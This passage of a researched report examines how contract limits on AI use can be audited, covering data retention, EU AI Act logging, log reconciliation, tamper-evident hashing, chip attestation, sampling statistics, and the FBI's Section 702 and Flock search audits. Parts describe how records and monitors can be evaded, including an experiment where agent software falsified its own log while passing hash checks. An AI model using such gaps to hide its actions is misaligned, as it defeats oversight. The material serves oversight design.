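All three companies also offered stricter privacy to customers they approved. Under a zero-retention term, the vendor processes the prompt and returns the response but stores neither. Microsoft let approved customers turn off the storage and human review in its abuse monitoring. Anthropic's zero-retention terms had exceptions for legal duties and misuse, and allowed the company to keep its safety classifiers' results. Anthropic could therefore know that a customer had sent a suspicious prompt but be unable to show an auditor the prompt.

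Customers have good reasons to want zero-retention terms. A hospital's prompts may contain medical histories, and a law firm's may contain its clients' secrets. Anything the vendor stores could leak, and a court could order the vendor to produce it. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect data under its zero-retention terms, because it had never stored that data.

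The same would be true if an auditor asked for the data. Suppose a bank has promised not to use a model to track people without their consent, and an auditor arrives on July 1 to check the previous six months. A vendor that deletes prompts after 30 days could provide at most June's prompts and any older ones it had flagged, while a vendor with zero retention could provide none. The auditor would then have to rely on copies from the bank, the party under examination, and would need separate proof that nobody had altered them.

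A vendor can keep some evidence of use without keeping the text of prompts and responses. Account names, times, the volume of use and the features a customer paid for may show that the customer is doing something it did not describe when it signed up. Microsoft used business records of this kind in 2025 to review an Israeli military customer's use of its cloud. Such records can give a vendor reason to ask questions, but they rarely show what a particular prompt was for.

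The parties can also agree that the customer keeps the full log for several years, the vendor deletes its copy, and an auditor has access to the customer's log. This protects the bank's account holders from a second company storing their data. It doesn't help a vendor that wants to look for breaches itself, and it fails if the customer stops logging.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act classes many systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk, so the requirement would cover some of the ordinary business uses that acceptable-use clauses address. The recorded events must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article does not generally require the system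 to save every prompt and response.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own names, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 imposes a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. If the authorities make a reasoned request, a provider must also give them access to the logs it controls. The Act does not give a vendor the right to read its customer's logs, so a vendor that wants access must negotiate it.

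The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them. For uses such as credit and hiring, they would begin by December 2027 at the latest. An auditor therefore has to check which date applies to a system before treating a missing log as a violation.

These rules do not cover the disputes over military use. Article 2 excludes systems that public or private organizations supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A system loses that exemption if someone also uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. For purely military systems, any duty to keep logs must come from national law, the armed forces' own rules or the contract.

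### What people did with the answer

Even a complete log of a model's use ends when the response reaches the user. An analyst can copy a list of names into an email, and a colleague in another agency can use it to decide whom to detain. The log would contain the request for the list but not how the list was used. Conversely, a prompt that looks like planning for an illegal operation may come from a training exercise.

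Limits that require human judgment are especially hard to check from the log. Central Command struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The Next Web quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, as warning that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. To test for that, an auditor would need to know how long each approval took, what intelligence the officer had, and how often officers rejected the system's suggestions.

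Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record who verified a system's results, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An auditor can learn from these logs whom to interview, but not how carefully those people checked the results.

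## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

An auditor who receives a customer's logs must first check that they are complete. Suppose an agency has used a model for a year, and the auditor is looking for perhaps 50 forbidden searches. The vendor's bill shows 1,000,000 calls to the model, but the agency's log holds only 985,000. The 15,000 missing calls could include all 50 searches, so the auditor could read every entry in the log, find nothing, and still not know whether the agency complied with the contract.

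### Comparing the log with an independent count

Auditors call this comparison reconciliation. A gap may have an innocent cause, such as the vendor billing for failed calls, the two systems closing the year in different time zones, or an outage stopping the log for a night. The auditor would therefore match the calls one by one, using an identifier that both sides record. An outage is plausible if the unmatched calls come from every office on the same night, but not if they come from one intelligence unit over six months. The auditor should also look for log entries with no matching billed call, because an agency that deletes 50 entries and invents 50 others leaves the total unchanged.

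Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that some second record of this kind is necessary. If the agency makes a forbidden search and never logs it, its log is the same as if it had made only the permitted searches. An auditor who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and "no breach" would be wrong in the first. Proving a breach takes less evidence, since one authentic record of a forbidden search can be enough. Zhao's proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the customer's control, which an auditor would have to establish separately.

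In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second record helps in detecting alterations. The program that drives an AI agent normally writes the only record of what the agent did. The researchers ran agents on software tasks and kept their own ledger of the traffic between that program and the model. They then altered one item in each of 66 of the program's records. Comparing the records with the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a separate test without the ledger, one of the better AI readers noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

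The ledger also showed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, left out some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs. An auditor should therefore expect some missing entries even in an honest customer's records.

Dai and colleagues controlled the computers, so they could put their ledger wherever they liked. An auditor has to find a second record that already exists or get the parties to create one. If the vendor runs the model, its bill may serve as that record. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that vendors charge by the token, a piece of a word, and that the customer cannot see how many tokens the model generated. In its example, a dishonest vendor charges for seven tokens when the answer has four. But an inflated bill would make records seem to be missing, not hide a breach, and the auditor can instead count calls,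 which the customer also sees.

If the vendor sells through a cloud company, that company can supply the count of calls. Volume figures like those Anthropic received from one provider would be enough. On a classified network with a flat fee, there may be no such count, and someone would have to set up a counter at a gateway that every call passes through. That count would not be independent if the people who run the gateway report to the unit under examination.

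Reconciliation is hardest when the customer has downloaded the weights, because no other party handles the calls. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where researchers discussed sensors that record how much power AI chips draw. These might show that machines were busy when the log shows no use, but the report calls their measurements noisy and coarse. The sensors could not count individual searches.

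### Making later changes visible

An agency could also leave every entry in place and change what it says, for example by reducing the number of people in a search from 500 to 40. The bill would still match. A tamper-evident log exposes such changes, provided they come after the agency has committed itself to the original. It works in four steps:

1. The logging software computes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short code that depends on the whole entry. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second entry with the same one.
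2. The software joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.
3. The customer signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, and gives it to someone outside its control, such as the auditor. It might do this every hour.
4. Later, the auditor picks an entry. The customer hands it over with the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the one received earlier.

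To check one entry in a log of four, the auditor needs the entry and two hashes, one for its neighbor and one for the other pair. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 2^20 entries, about a million, requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, calls this check an inclusion proof. A related check, the consistency proof, shows that the customer has only added entries since the previous root, without changing earlier ones.

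The root reveals practically nothing about the entries, so an agency could release it without releasing any classified text. If the agency discovered in March that someone had run an embarrassing search in January, it could not remove the search from the log without contradicting the roots that outsiders already held. Even if the agency lost the whole log, outsiders would know how many entries it had contained.

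The technique is old and uses few computing resources. Certificate Transparency, standardized in the IETF's *RFC 9162*, uses it for the digital certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates, and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes software for small devices that processed more than 130,000 entries a second. At that speed, processing a full year of the agency's entries would take about eight seconds.

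The tree proves only that nobody changed the entries after the customer handed over the root. It does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every use. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a program falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The record's chain of hashes passed the check all 28 times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, states that completeness is not one of the log's goals.

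### Checking which software ran

The customer would find it harder to omit entries if the model could not run without the logging software. Remote attestation, in which a computer chip signs a statement about which software it is running, could help ensure this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how attestation works and how it might apply to oversight.

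The parties first agree on the program that runs the model, the classifier that screens prompts, and the logger. They build this software from source code that the auditor has inspected and compute its hash, which becomes the expected value. When the customer's machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the hashes into a measurement.

The auditor then sends the machine a new random number so that the machine cannot replay an old answer. The chip returns the number and the measurement, signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, says that each of its Blackwell chips has a private key fused into it and that no software can read this key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against the expected value. The measurement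 will not match the expected value if someone has removed the classifier.

The software runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory is encrypted so that even the operator cannot read it. An agency could use one in its own data center, and the vendor would supply encrypted weights and release the key only after the machine had passed the check. The agency would keep its prompts in-house but could not read the weights. The auditor would see only the attestation, the log's roots and whatever totals the contract allowed, such as the number of prompts the classifier flagged.

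Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores. Attestation could let the company receive a monthly total and know that the agreed software had produced it, without seeing a classified prompt.

Gloria Z identifies a serious gap in this plan. An attestation covers only one running copy of the software, so the operator could run a second, unmonitored copy on the same machine. That would be disastrous for a treaty on all AI computing, but it matters less for a contract about one vendor's model, because the second copy would not have the key to the weights. But if the agency already holds an unencrypted copy of the model, even a perfect attestation from one machine shows nothing about other machines.

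The measurement must also include every setting that affects the result. Gloria Z notes that a security firm reviewing WhatsApp's system treated incomplete measurements as a major source of vulnerabilities. Even a complete measurement does not show how well the classifier recognizes surveillance. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have published weaknesses in these protections. The protections are generally weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, such as a government agency that runs its own data center.

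Chips can now run in protected mode with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, although the 30–40% figure is unfavorable to it. Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The AViD workshop report described current versions of the technology as generally unsuitable for the largest models.

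### Auditing inside a protected machine

A protected machine can also run the audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built for cases in which a vendor will not show an auditor its model and the auditor will not show the vendor its test questions. Each party loads its material in encrypted form. The machine runs the test, publishes the score, and signs a statement linking the score to that model and that test.

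The researchers tested the method on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. Because their protected machine had no AI chip, it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They expected a version on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary processing, and later speed measurements suggest the cost would be lower than that.

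Their prototype tests a model, but an auditor could use the same design to check an agency's conduct by searching its log. The agency would load the log, the auditor would load the search program, and the only output would be the number of suspected breaches. The auditor would still need the reconciliation and the roots to know that the agency had loaded the real log.

### Checking the model's answers

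Research on verifiable inference, which means proving that a particular model produced a particular output, mostly addresses the opposite suspicion, that a vendor is cheating its customer by secretly running a cheaper model. Some of it could also help test a customer's log.

The simplest way to check a logged response is to run the prompt again. Language models choose their words partly at random, but if both runs use the same random seed, the second should produce nearly the same text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly detect whether a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. The method costs the provider nothing extra. If the log included the seeds, an auditor could rerun a sample of prompts to find responses that the agency had rewritten before logging them,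 but this would not reveal prompts missing from the log.

The checker also needs the weights and the full text of the prompts. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of commercial services never have the weights. In an audit of an agency, the vendor has the weights and the agency has the prompts, so the auditor would need access to both.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting one party prove the result of a computation without revealing the private data in it. They are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collected published results in which academic systems needed roughly 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per token, mostly on small models. One company reported 0.019 seconds on a much larger model. Song's system took 450 seconds of chip time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, though an ordinary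 processor could check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. At the system's default settings, a vendor could also skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check.

Other researchers have reduced the cost by proving less:

- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers, and includes one run on a model with 70 billion parameters.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares 388 seconds for a full proof with 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the computation, under weaker security assumptions.
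- Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report adding less than 1% to the running time of a Llama 2 model.

None of these proofs would show whether a prompt was permitted. They would be most useful if a contract required the customer to use a specific version of the model, such as one with extra safeguards.

### Usage statistics that hide individual prompts

A vendor may want to know what customers do with its model without having employees read their prompts. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, which uses AI to remove identifying details from conversations and group them by topic, and withholds groups that are too small. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that goes further. A language model analyzes the conversations inside protected machines, which release only totals. The system uses differential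 privacy, which adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out what any one person contributed. Before sending data, users' devices can confirm which software will process it.

These statistics could reveal that an agency contracted for a model to summarize benefit claims but uses it mainly to analyze travel records. They are poorly suited to finding 50 forbidden searches among 1,000,000 calls, or 0.005% of the total, because the minimum group sizes and the noise are meant to hide small numbers of unusual cases. A contract that relies on such statistics should also let an auditor examine individual entries when the totals look wrong.

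OpenAI is trying to detect individual cases while protecting privacy. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that encryption and attestation can support safety checks without giving staff broad access to users' data. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes a related project, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect dangerous patterns while limiting access to business customers' information.

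### What is already in use

Reconciliation and tamper-evident logs are mature methods, but AI developers have been slow to adopt them. Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for running AI agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program.

Attestation has reached commercial products. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil as having systems in production. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere also sells a protected service and plans to publish the service's software so that auditors can confirm that it does not keep or leak data. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a protected service.

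In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) estimated that providers specializing in protected machines still handle at most 0.5% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' prompts to many AI providers. OpenRouter is the one market with public figures on this use. Miller also stressed that the protection works only if the provider switches it on.

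Customers want these products mainly because they distrust vendors. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that OpenRouter withdrew 125 model services from its zero-retention list in November 2026 after an outside investigation found evidence of privacy failures. The same technology could let a vendor check a customer, but only if the customer agreed, and a military customer has less reason to agree to checks than a vendor trying to win sales.

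Attested audits and zero-knowledge proofs for large models are still mostly prototypes. But a contract signed today could require a count of calls from the cloud provider and an hourly root sent to an auditor, neither of which would need new chips or reveal prompts.

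## Searching the records for forbidden uses

An auditor with a complete log still has to find the forbidden uses in it. Suppose an agency's staff hold one million sessions with a model in a month, where a session is one continuous exchange between a user and the model, and 50 of those sessions break the contract. The auditor does not know in advance whether there are 50 breaches or none. Reading the whole log at five minutes a session would take about 40 people a full year.

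### Random samples

The auditor could instead read sessions picked at random. If a fraction p of all sessions is forbidden, a random session is permitted with probability 1 − p. The probability that n random sessions are all permitted is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is 50 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.00005. Reading 3,000 sessions would take one person about six weeks, with only about a 14% chance of finding at least one breach. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read nearly 60,000. If breaches were more common, say 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 would give the same chance.

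The auditor is also more likely to find a breach if the log can be used to narrow the search. Under the sample clause suggested earlier, the log would mark every task that used covered records, such as location data. Suppose 20,000 sessions used such records, including all 50 breaches. A random sample of 3,000 from that group would find at least one breach more than 99.9% of the time. This works only if users label their sessions correctly, so the auditor would also have to sample the unlabeled ones.

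### Adding a classifier

A classifier can narrow the search without relying on users' labels. Suppose it scans all one million sessions, catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted sessions. It flags about 5,040 sessions, of which 40 are real breaches. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, but breaches are about 160 times as common among the flagged sessions as in the whole log. An auditor who reads 300 of the flagged sessions at random, which takes about 25 hours, has about a 91% chance of finding at least one breach.

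The result is much worse if the classifier catches fewer breaches:

| Share of breaches caught | Sessions flagged | Real breaches among them | Chance that reading 300 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,040 | 40 | 91% |
| 40% | 5,020 | 20 | 70% |
| 20% | 5,010 | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 5,005 | 5 | 26% |

False alarms also make breaches harder to find. If a classifier caught 80% of breaches but wrongly flagged 5% of permitted sessions, the 40 breaches it caught would be among some 50,000 flags, and a reviewer who read 300 of those flags at random would have only about a 21% chance of finding a breach.

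The auditor cannot work out the catch rate from the flagged sessions, because the missed breaches are not among them. Sampling the unflagged sessions hardly helps. If the classifier missed 10 breaches, a random sample of 3,000 would find one of them about 3% of the time. A better test is to run the classifier on example sessions that experts have already judged, and count how many of the forbidden ones it flags. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of breach the experts thought to include.

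### What a prompt leaves out

A reviewer who reads a flagged session may still be unable to tell whether it was a breach. Suppose a user asks a model to list everywhere a certain phone has been in the past month. The user might be looking for a missing hiker, investigating a smuggler or following a former partner, and the prompt could be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs information from outside the session, such as who assigned the work and whose phone it was.

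Users rarely tell a model why they want something, and when they do, the explanation may be incomplete or untrue. A session may also cover only a small part of a longer project, or come from software that sends the same standard prompt for every task. A clause that forbids a defined act avoids some of these problems, but to apply its exceptions, a reviewer still has to find out whether there really was a court order or an emergency.

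### Review and adjudication

Reviewers therefore need access to case files or work orders, and the ability to question the user. They will also make mistakes. In the example above, the 300 sessions contain an average of 2.4 real breaches. If reviewers recognize only half of the breaches they read, the chance of finding at least one falls from 91% to 70%. If they also misjudge 1% of the permitted sessions, they will make about three false accusations, more than the average number of real breaches.

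A second reviewer should judge each suspected breach without knowing the first one's verdict, and the user should have a chance to explain. If whoever settles the reviewers' disagreements records the reasons, later reviewers can treat similar cases the same way.

### What a clean result permits an auditor to say

Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 random sessions and finds no breach. The auditor can then say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1,000 of the month's one million sessions were forbidden. If there were more, the sample would include one at least 95% of the time. But if there were only 50, the sample would probably miss them all. A clean sample of 60,000 would lower the limit to about 50.

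Finding no breaches in 300 flagged sessions would put the upper limit on total breaches at about 60 if the classifier catches 80% of breaches, but at about 250 if it catches 20%. An auditor's report should therefore state the catch rate and how the auditor tested it. All these figures also assume that the reviewers recognize every breach they read.

Checking a sample of records cannot establish that there were no breaches. This limitation may be acceptable for a bank's duty to review loan recommendations, where a small error rate is tolerable, but it matters more for a ban on autonomous weapons, where a single breach could kill people.

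### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The US government has audited a similar limit for years. Section 702 of FISA, enacted in 2008, allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The data also includes messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners. FBI staff may search their portion of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address, but only to find foreign intelligence. They must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find such intelligence, and must design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary information.

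*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, covers the history of these audits. In 2018, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, found that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated the law and the Constitution. It also found that the FBI, unlike the other agencies with access, did not make staff explain in writing why they were searching for an American, which made the searches harder to audit.

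The FBI introduced written justifications in 2019, but let staff choose one from a menu. Justice Department reviewers later found improper searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021, the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a statement of facts. The FBI then required staff to write an explanation in their own words, and since September 2023 they have had to write it before running the search.

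In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). It required a supervisor or attorney to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. The FBI also does its own audit, so each search now gets three reviews, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

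### How much the FBI's compliance improved

Of the searches that the Justice Department reviewed, about 9.4% failed the legal standard in 2021, 3.1% in 2022, and less than 1% in the year after RISAA. The Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* puts compliance with all rules, including those on labeling and paperwork, at about 98% in 2023. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the reviewed searches for Americans.

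The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. PCLOB warns that the earlier rates came from short reviews of selected field offices, usually 20 to 30, and may not represent the whole FBI. A single person can also change the rate. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of reviewed searches broke the rules, but without one analyst's errors the figure would have been 1.61%. An auditor who samples AI logs from a few offices could have the same problem.

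The figures for the year after RISAA are more reliable because the Justice Department reviewed all of the roughly 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans. It found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard, but 37 of those contained only typing errors, and in another 13 the user had searched more broadly than planned or approved. The other 18, or 0.2% of all the searches, lacked sufficient facts to justify them. The remaining violations were mostly missing approvals. DOJ OIG did not judge individual searches, so these figures depend on the Justice Department reviewers' decisions.

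Even a low error rate can mean many improper searches if staff run enough searches. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, estimated in *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) that the FBI ran more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022.

### Disputes, labels and a missing record

The FBI and the Justice Department sometimes disagreed about which searches were improper. In an April 2022 opinion quoted by CDT, the surveillance court described searches that reviewers had judged to be violations but that the FBI, "sometimes at the management level," insisted were proper. The court had earlier called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient." Because the Justice Department must report violations to the court, an outside body could settle these disagreements, as the jointly chosen auditor would under the sample clause.

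The FBI also has a procedure for deciding how much blame its employees deserve. Employees get a chance to explain, and then an assistant director decides whether they were negligent. The FBI found negligence in six of the more than 800 matters decided between June 2023 and November 2024. It referred one employee for investigation of possible reckless or intentional misconduct. The many typing mistakes suggest that most of the errors may well have been innocent, but the FBI was judging its own staff.

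The full audit covers only the searches that users label as searches for Americans. To check the labels, reviewers took a random sample of 498 other searches and found four violations, two of which were mislabeled searches for Americans. This suggests that the true violation rate was probably between 0.2% and 2%. A sample of this size is useful for measuring a fairly common error, but it would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the 50 forbidden sessions in the AI example.

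The reviewers work from logs that the FBI sends them and cannot open its search system themselves. Around August 2024, they learned that one of the system's filters was running searches without recording them. They could not determine whether each search was proper, although they thought most would have been. DOJ OIG notes that the reviewers have sometimes discovered such problems while watching FBI staff use the system. The FBI has since changed the filter so that it records each search.

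### Cost and present status

The Justice Department could review every search because there were so few. The FBI used almost 3 million search terms for Americans in the year to November 2021, a figure inflated by one investigation of foreign hackers. It used 5,518 in the year to November 2024 and 7,413 in the following year. Much of the fall followed a 2021 change that excluded Section 702 data from searches unless the user chose to include it. An agency with one million AI sessions a month would produce more than 1,300 times as many records as the department reviewed in the year after RISAA.

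Auditing may also discourage proper searches. Witnesses told DOJ OIG about "audit fatigue" and colleagues' fear of "FISA jail," their term for the penalties. Several worried that the FBI could miss threats. This evidence is anecdotal, and none of the employees who ran searches said they were personally reluctant.

Section 702 has lapsed. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that the deadline passed in June without a renewal, for the first time since 2008. The surveillance can apparently continue for now, because the court certified it until March 2027 and the certification remains valid without the statute, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* attributes the news of the certification to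 lawmakers and congressional aides.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that in November, supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Congress took office. They hoped to use the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). RISAA, as enacted, required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American, but that requirement was to end by April 20, 2026. The inspector general recommended that the full audits continue after that date, whatever Congress did.

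### Flock Safety's search logs

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their license plates. Police officers can search for a plate in their own agency's data and in data that other agencies share. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from the campaign website Have I Been Flocked?, explains that an agency's main log lists its own officers' searches, with names, plates, reasons and case numbers. A separate network log lists other agencies' searches of the agency's cameras.

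Members of the public can request these logs under public-records laws, so they have much more access to them than to the FBI's. Have I Been Flocked? has collected records of about 243 million searches. It publishes reports on searches whose stated reasons mention immigration enforcement, protests, religious gatherings or journalists. These reports can show that officers gave such a reason, but they miss searches with vague or false reasons.

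After conflicting media reports about its work with federal agencies, Flock checked the same logs that its customers use and corrected its own account. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), acknowledged that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. He also disclosed limited pilot programs with two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, including Customs and Border Protection.

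The reasons officers enter for searches are often of little use to an auditor. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that Flock's system accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe" as reasons. A case number is more useful because the auditor can look up the case, but it is often missing. In the Evanston police logs summarized in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Agency Records*, 25,910 of 25,911 searches have a reason, but only 829 have a case number. Officers may not have entered the missing numbers, or the police may not have released them.

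### What Flock changed

In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose an offense type from a menu based on national crime-reporting categories. The written reason became optional, according to a company post quoted by Have I Been Flocked? The site also reproduced a screenshot showing "City Planning/Traffic Analysis" as one of the choices. The FBI had made the opposite change, from a menu to written reasons, four years earlier. A menu makes searches easier to count and compare, but a reviewer who sees only "homicide" cannot tell what a particular car has to do with a homicide. The ACLU objected that officers could choose an acceptable purpose whether or not it was accurate.

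Flock Safety (2025) also told customers by email that network logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or their written reasons, to protect investigations and officers' safety. Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown* contradicts part of this, saying that network logs include any reasons and case numbers. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* says agencies can leave both out of the search records they publish. Van Pelt also questions the logs' integrity in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, reporting that 3–7% of entries changed daily between downloads.

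These cuts matter most to agencies that share their cameras. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, another campaign website, describes a South Carolina town with civilian audits and software that looks for unusual searches. Neither covers searches by the thousands of outside agencies that can use the town's cameras.

Flock announced stronger controls in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that before each search, officers would have to enter a code linking it to a case in their department's records. The system would flag emergency exceptions for review, and customers could choose the offense types for which outside agencies may search their data. The standard storage period for camera data would fall from 30 days to seven, except for evidence linked to a case. The shorter period protects drivers' privacy, but an auditor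 who arrives a month later may be unable to see what a search returned.

Flock also sells software that looks for suspicious searches. Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), which carries Flock's announcement, quotes praise from police in Virginia and Georgia who use Flock's tools. The company has since decided to give the software to all customers. The ACLU points out that nobody has independently evaluated it, so it is unknown what share of improper searches it catches.

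Software of this kind might well flag an officer who keeps searching for the same car, but someone would still have to find out why. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) describes a detective who lost his job after searching for his wife's license plate seven times. His lawyer says there was a medical emergency. The log records the searches, but a reviewer would need other records, perhaps from a hospital or dispatcher, to check the lawyer's claim.

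## Independent auditors and official overseers

Police departments that use Flock cameras mostly audit their own searches, using Flock's software. An audit by an outsider with no stake in the result would be more convincing. Accountants already sell something close to this, called third-party attestation.

### What an auditor's opinion contains

An attestation starts with a claim, usually by the party under examination. For example, an agency might state that between January and June no unit exceeded the 50-person limit in the earlier sample clause, apart from logged exceptions. The auditor needs criteria, the rules for deciding whether the claim is true. American attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The clause's definitions would probably qualify, but a requirement for "appropriate" human oversight probably would not. The auditor then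 collects evidence, such as the log, an independent count of calls and a sample of sessions.

How much evidence an auditor gathers depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, the auditor tests enough to state that, in their opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and compares figures, and then states only that nothing they found suggests the claim is wrong. A reader could easily mistake that for a finding of no breaches, even though the auditor may have opened very few sessions.

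The parties can also hire an auditor to follow a fixed list of steps, such as matching every billed call to a log entry, and report the results without giving an opinion. This may be the most realistic starting point, because auditors have no established standard for checking what a customer did with an AI model.

The phrase "in all material respects" could also let an auditor overlook serious breaches. In financial accounts, an error is material if it could affect a reader's decisions, so auditors can tolerate small ones. If 50 of an agency's million sessions were forbidden, an auditor who thought in percentages might well approve the claim that the limits were honored, because 99.995% of sessions were permitted. But a single attack by a forbidden autonomous weapon should be material. The contract needs to specify how many breaches of each limit would make the claim false.

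Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra was writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. It is easier to determine whether an analyst searched 500 people's travel records, because that concerns a past event. But an auditor still needs a precise claim to check, and the published passages of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement do not require the Department to make one.

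### Why a security certificate is not enough

Many AI vendors advertise a SOC 2 report, a type of attestation created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An auditor examines how a company protects the data it handles for others. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

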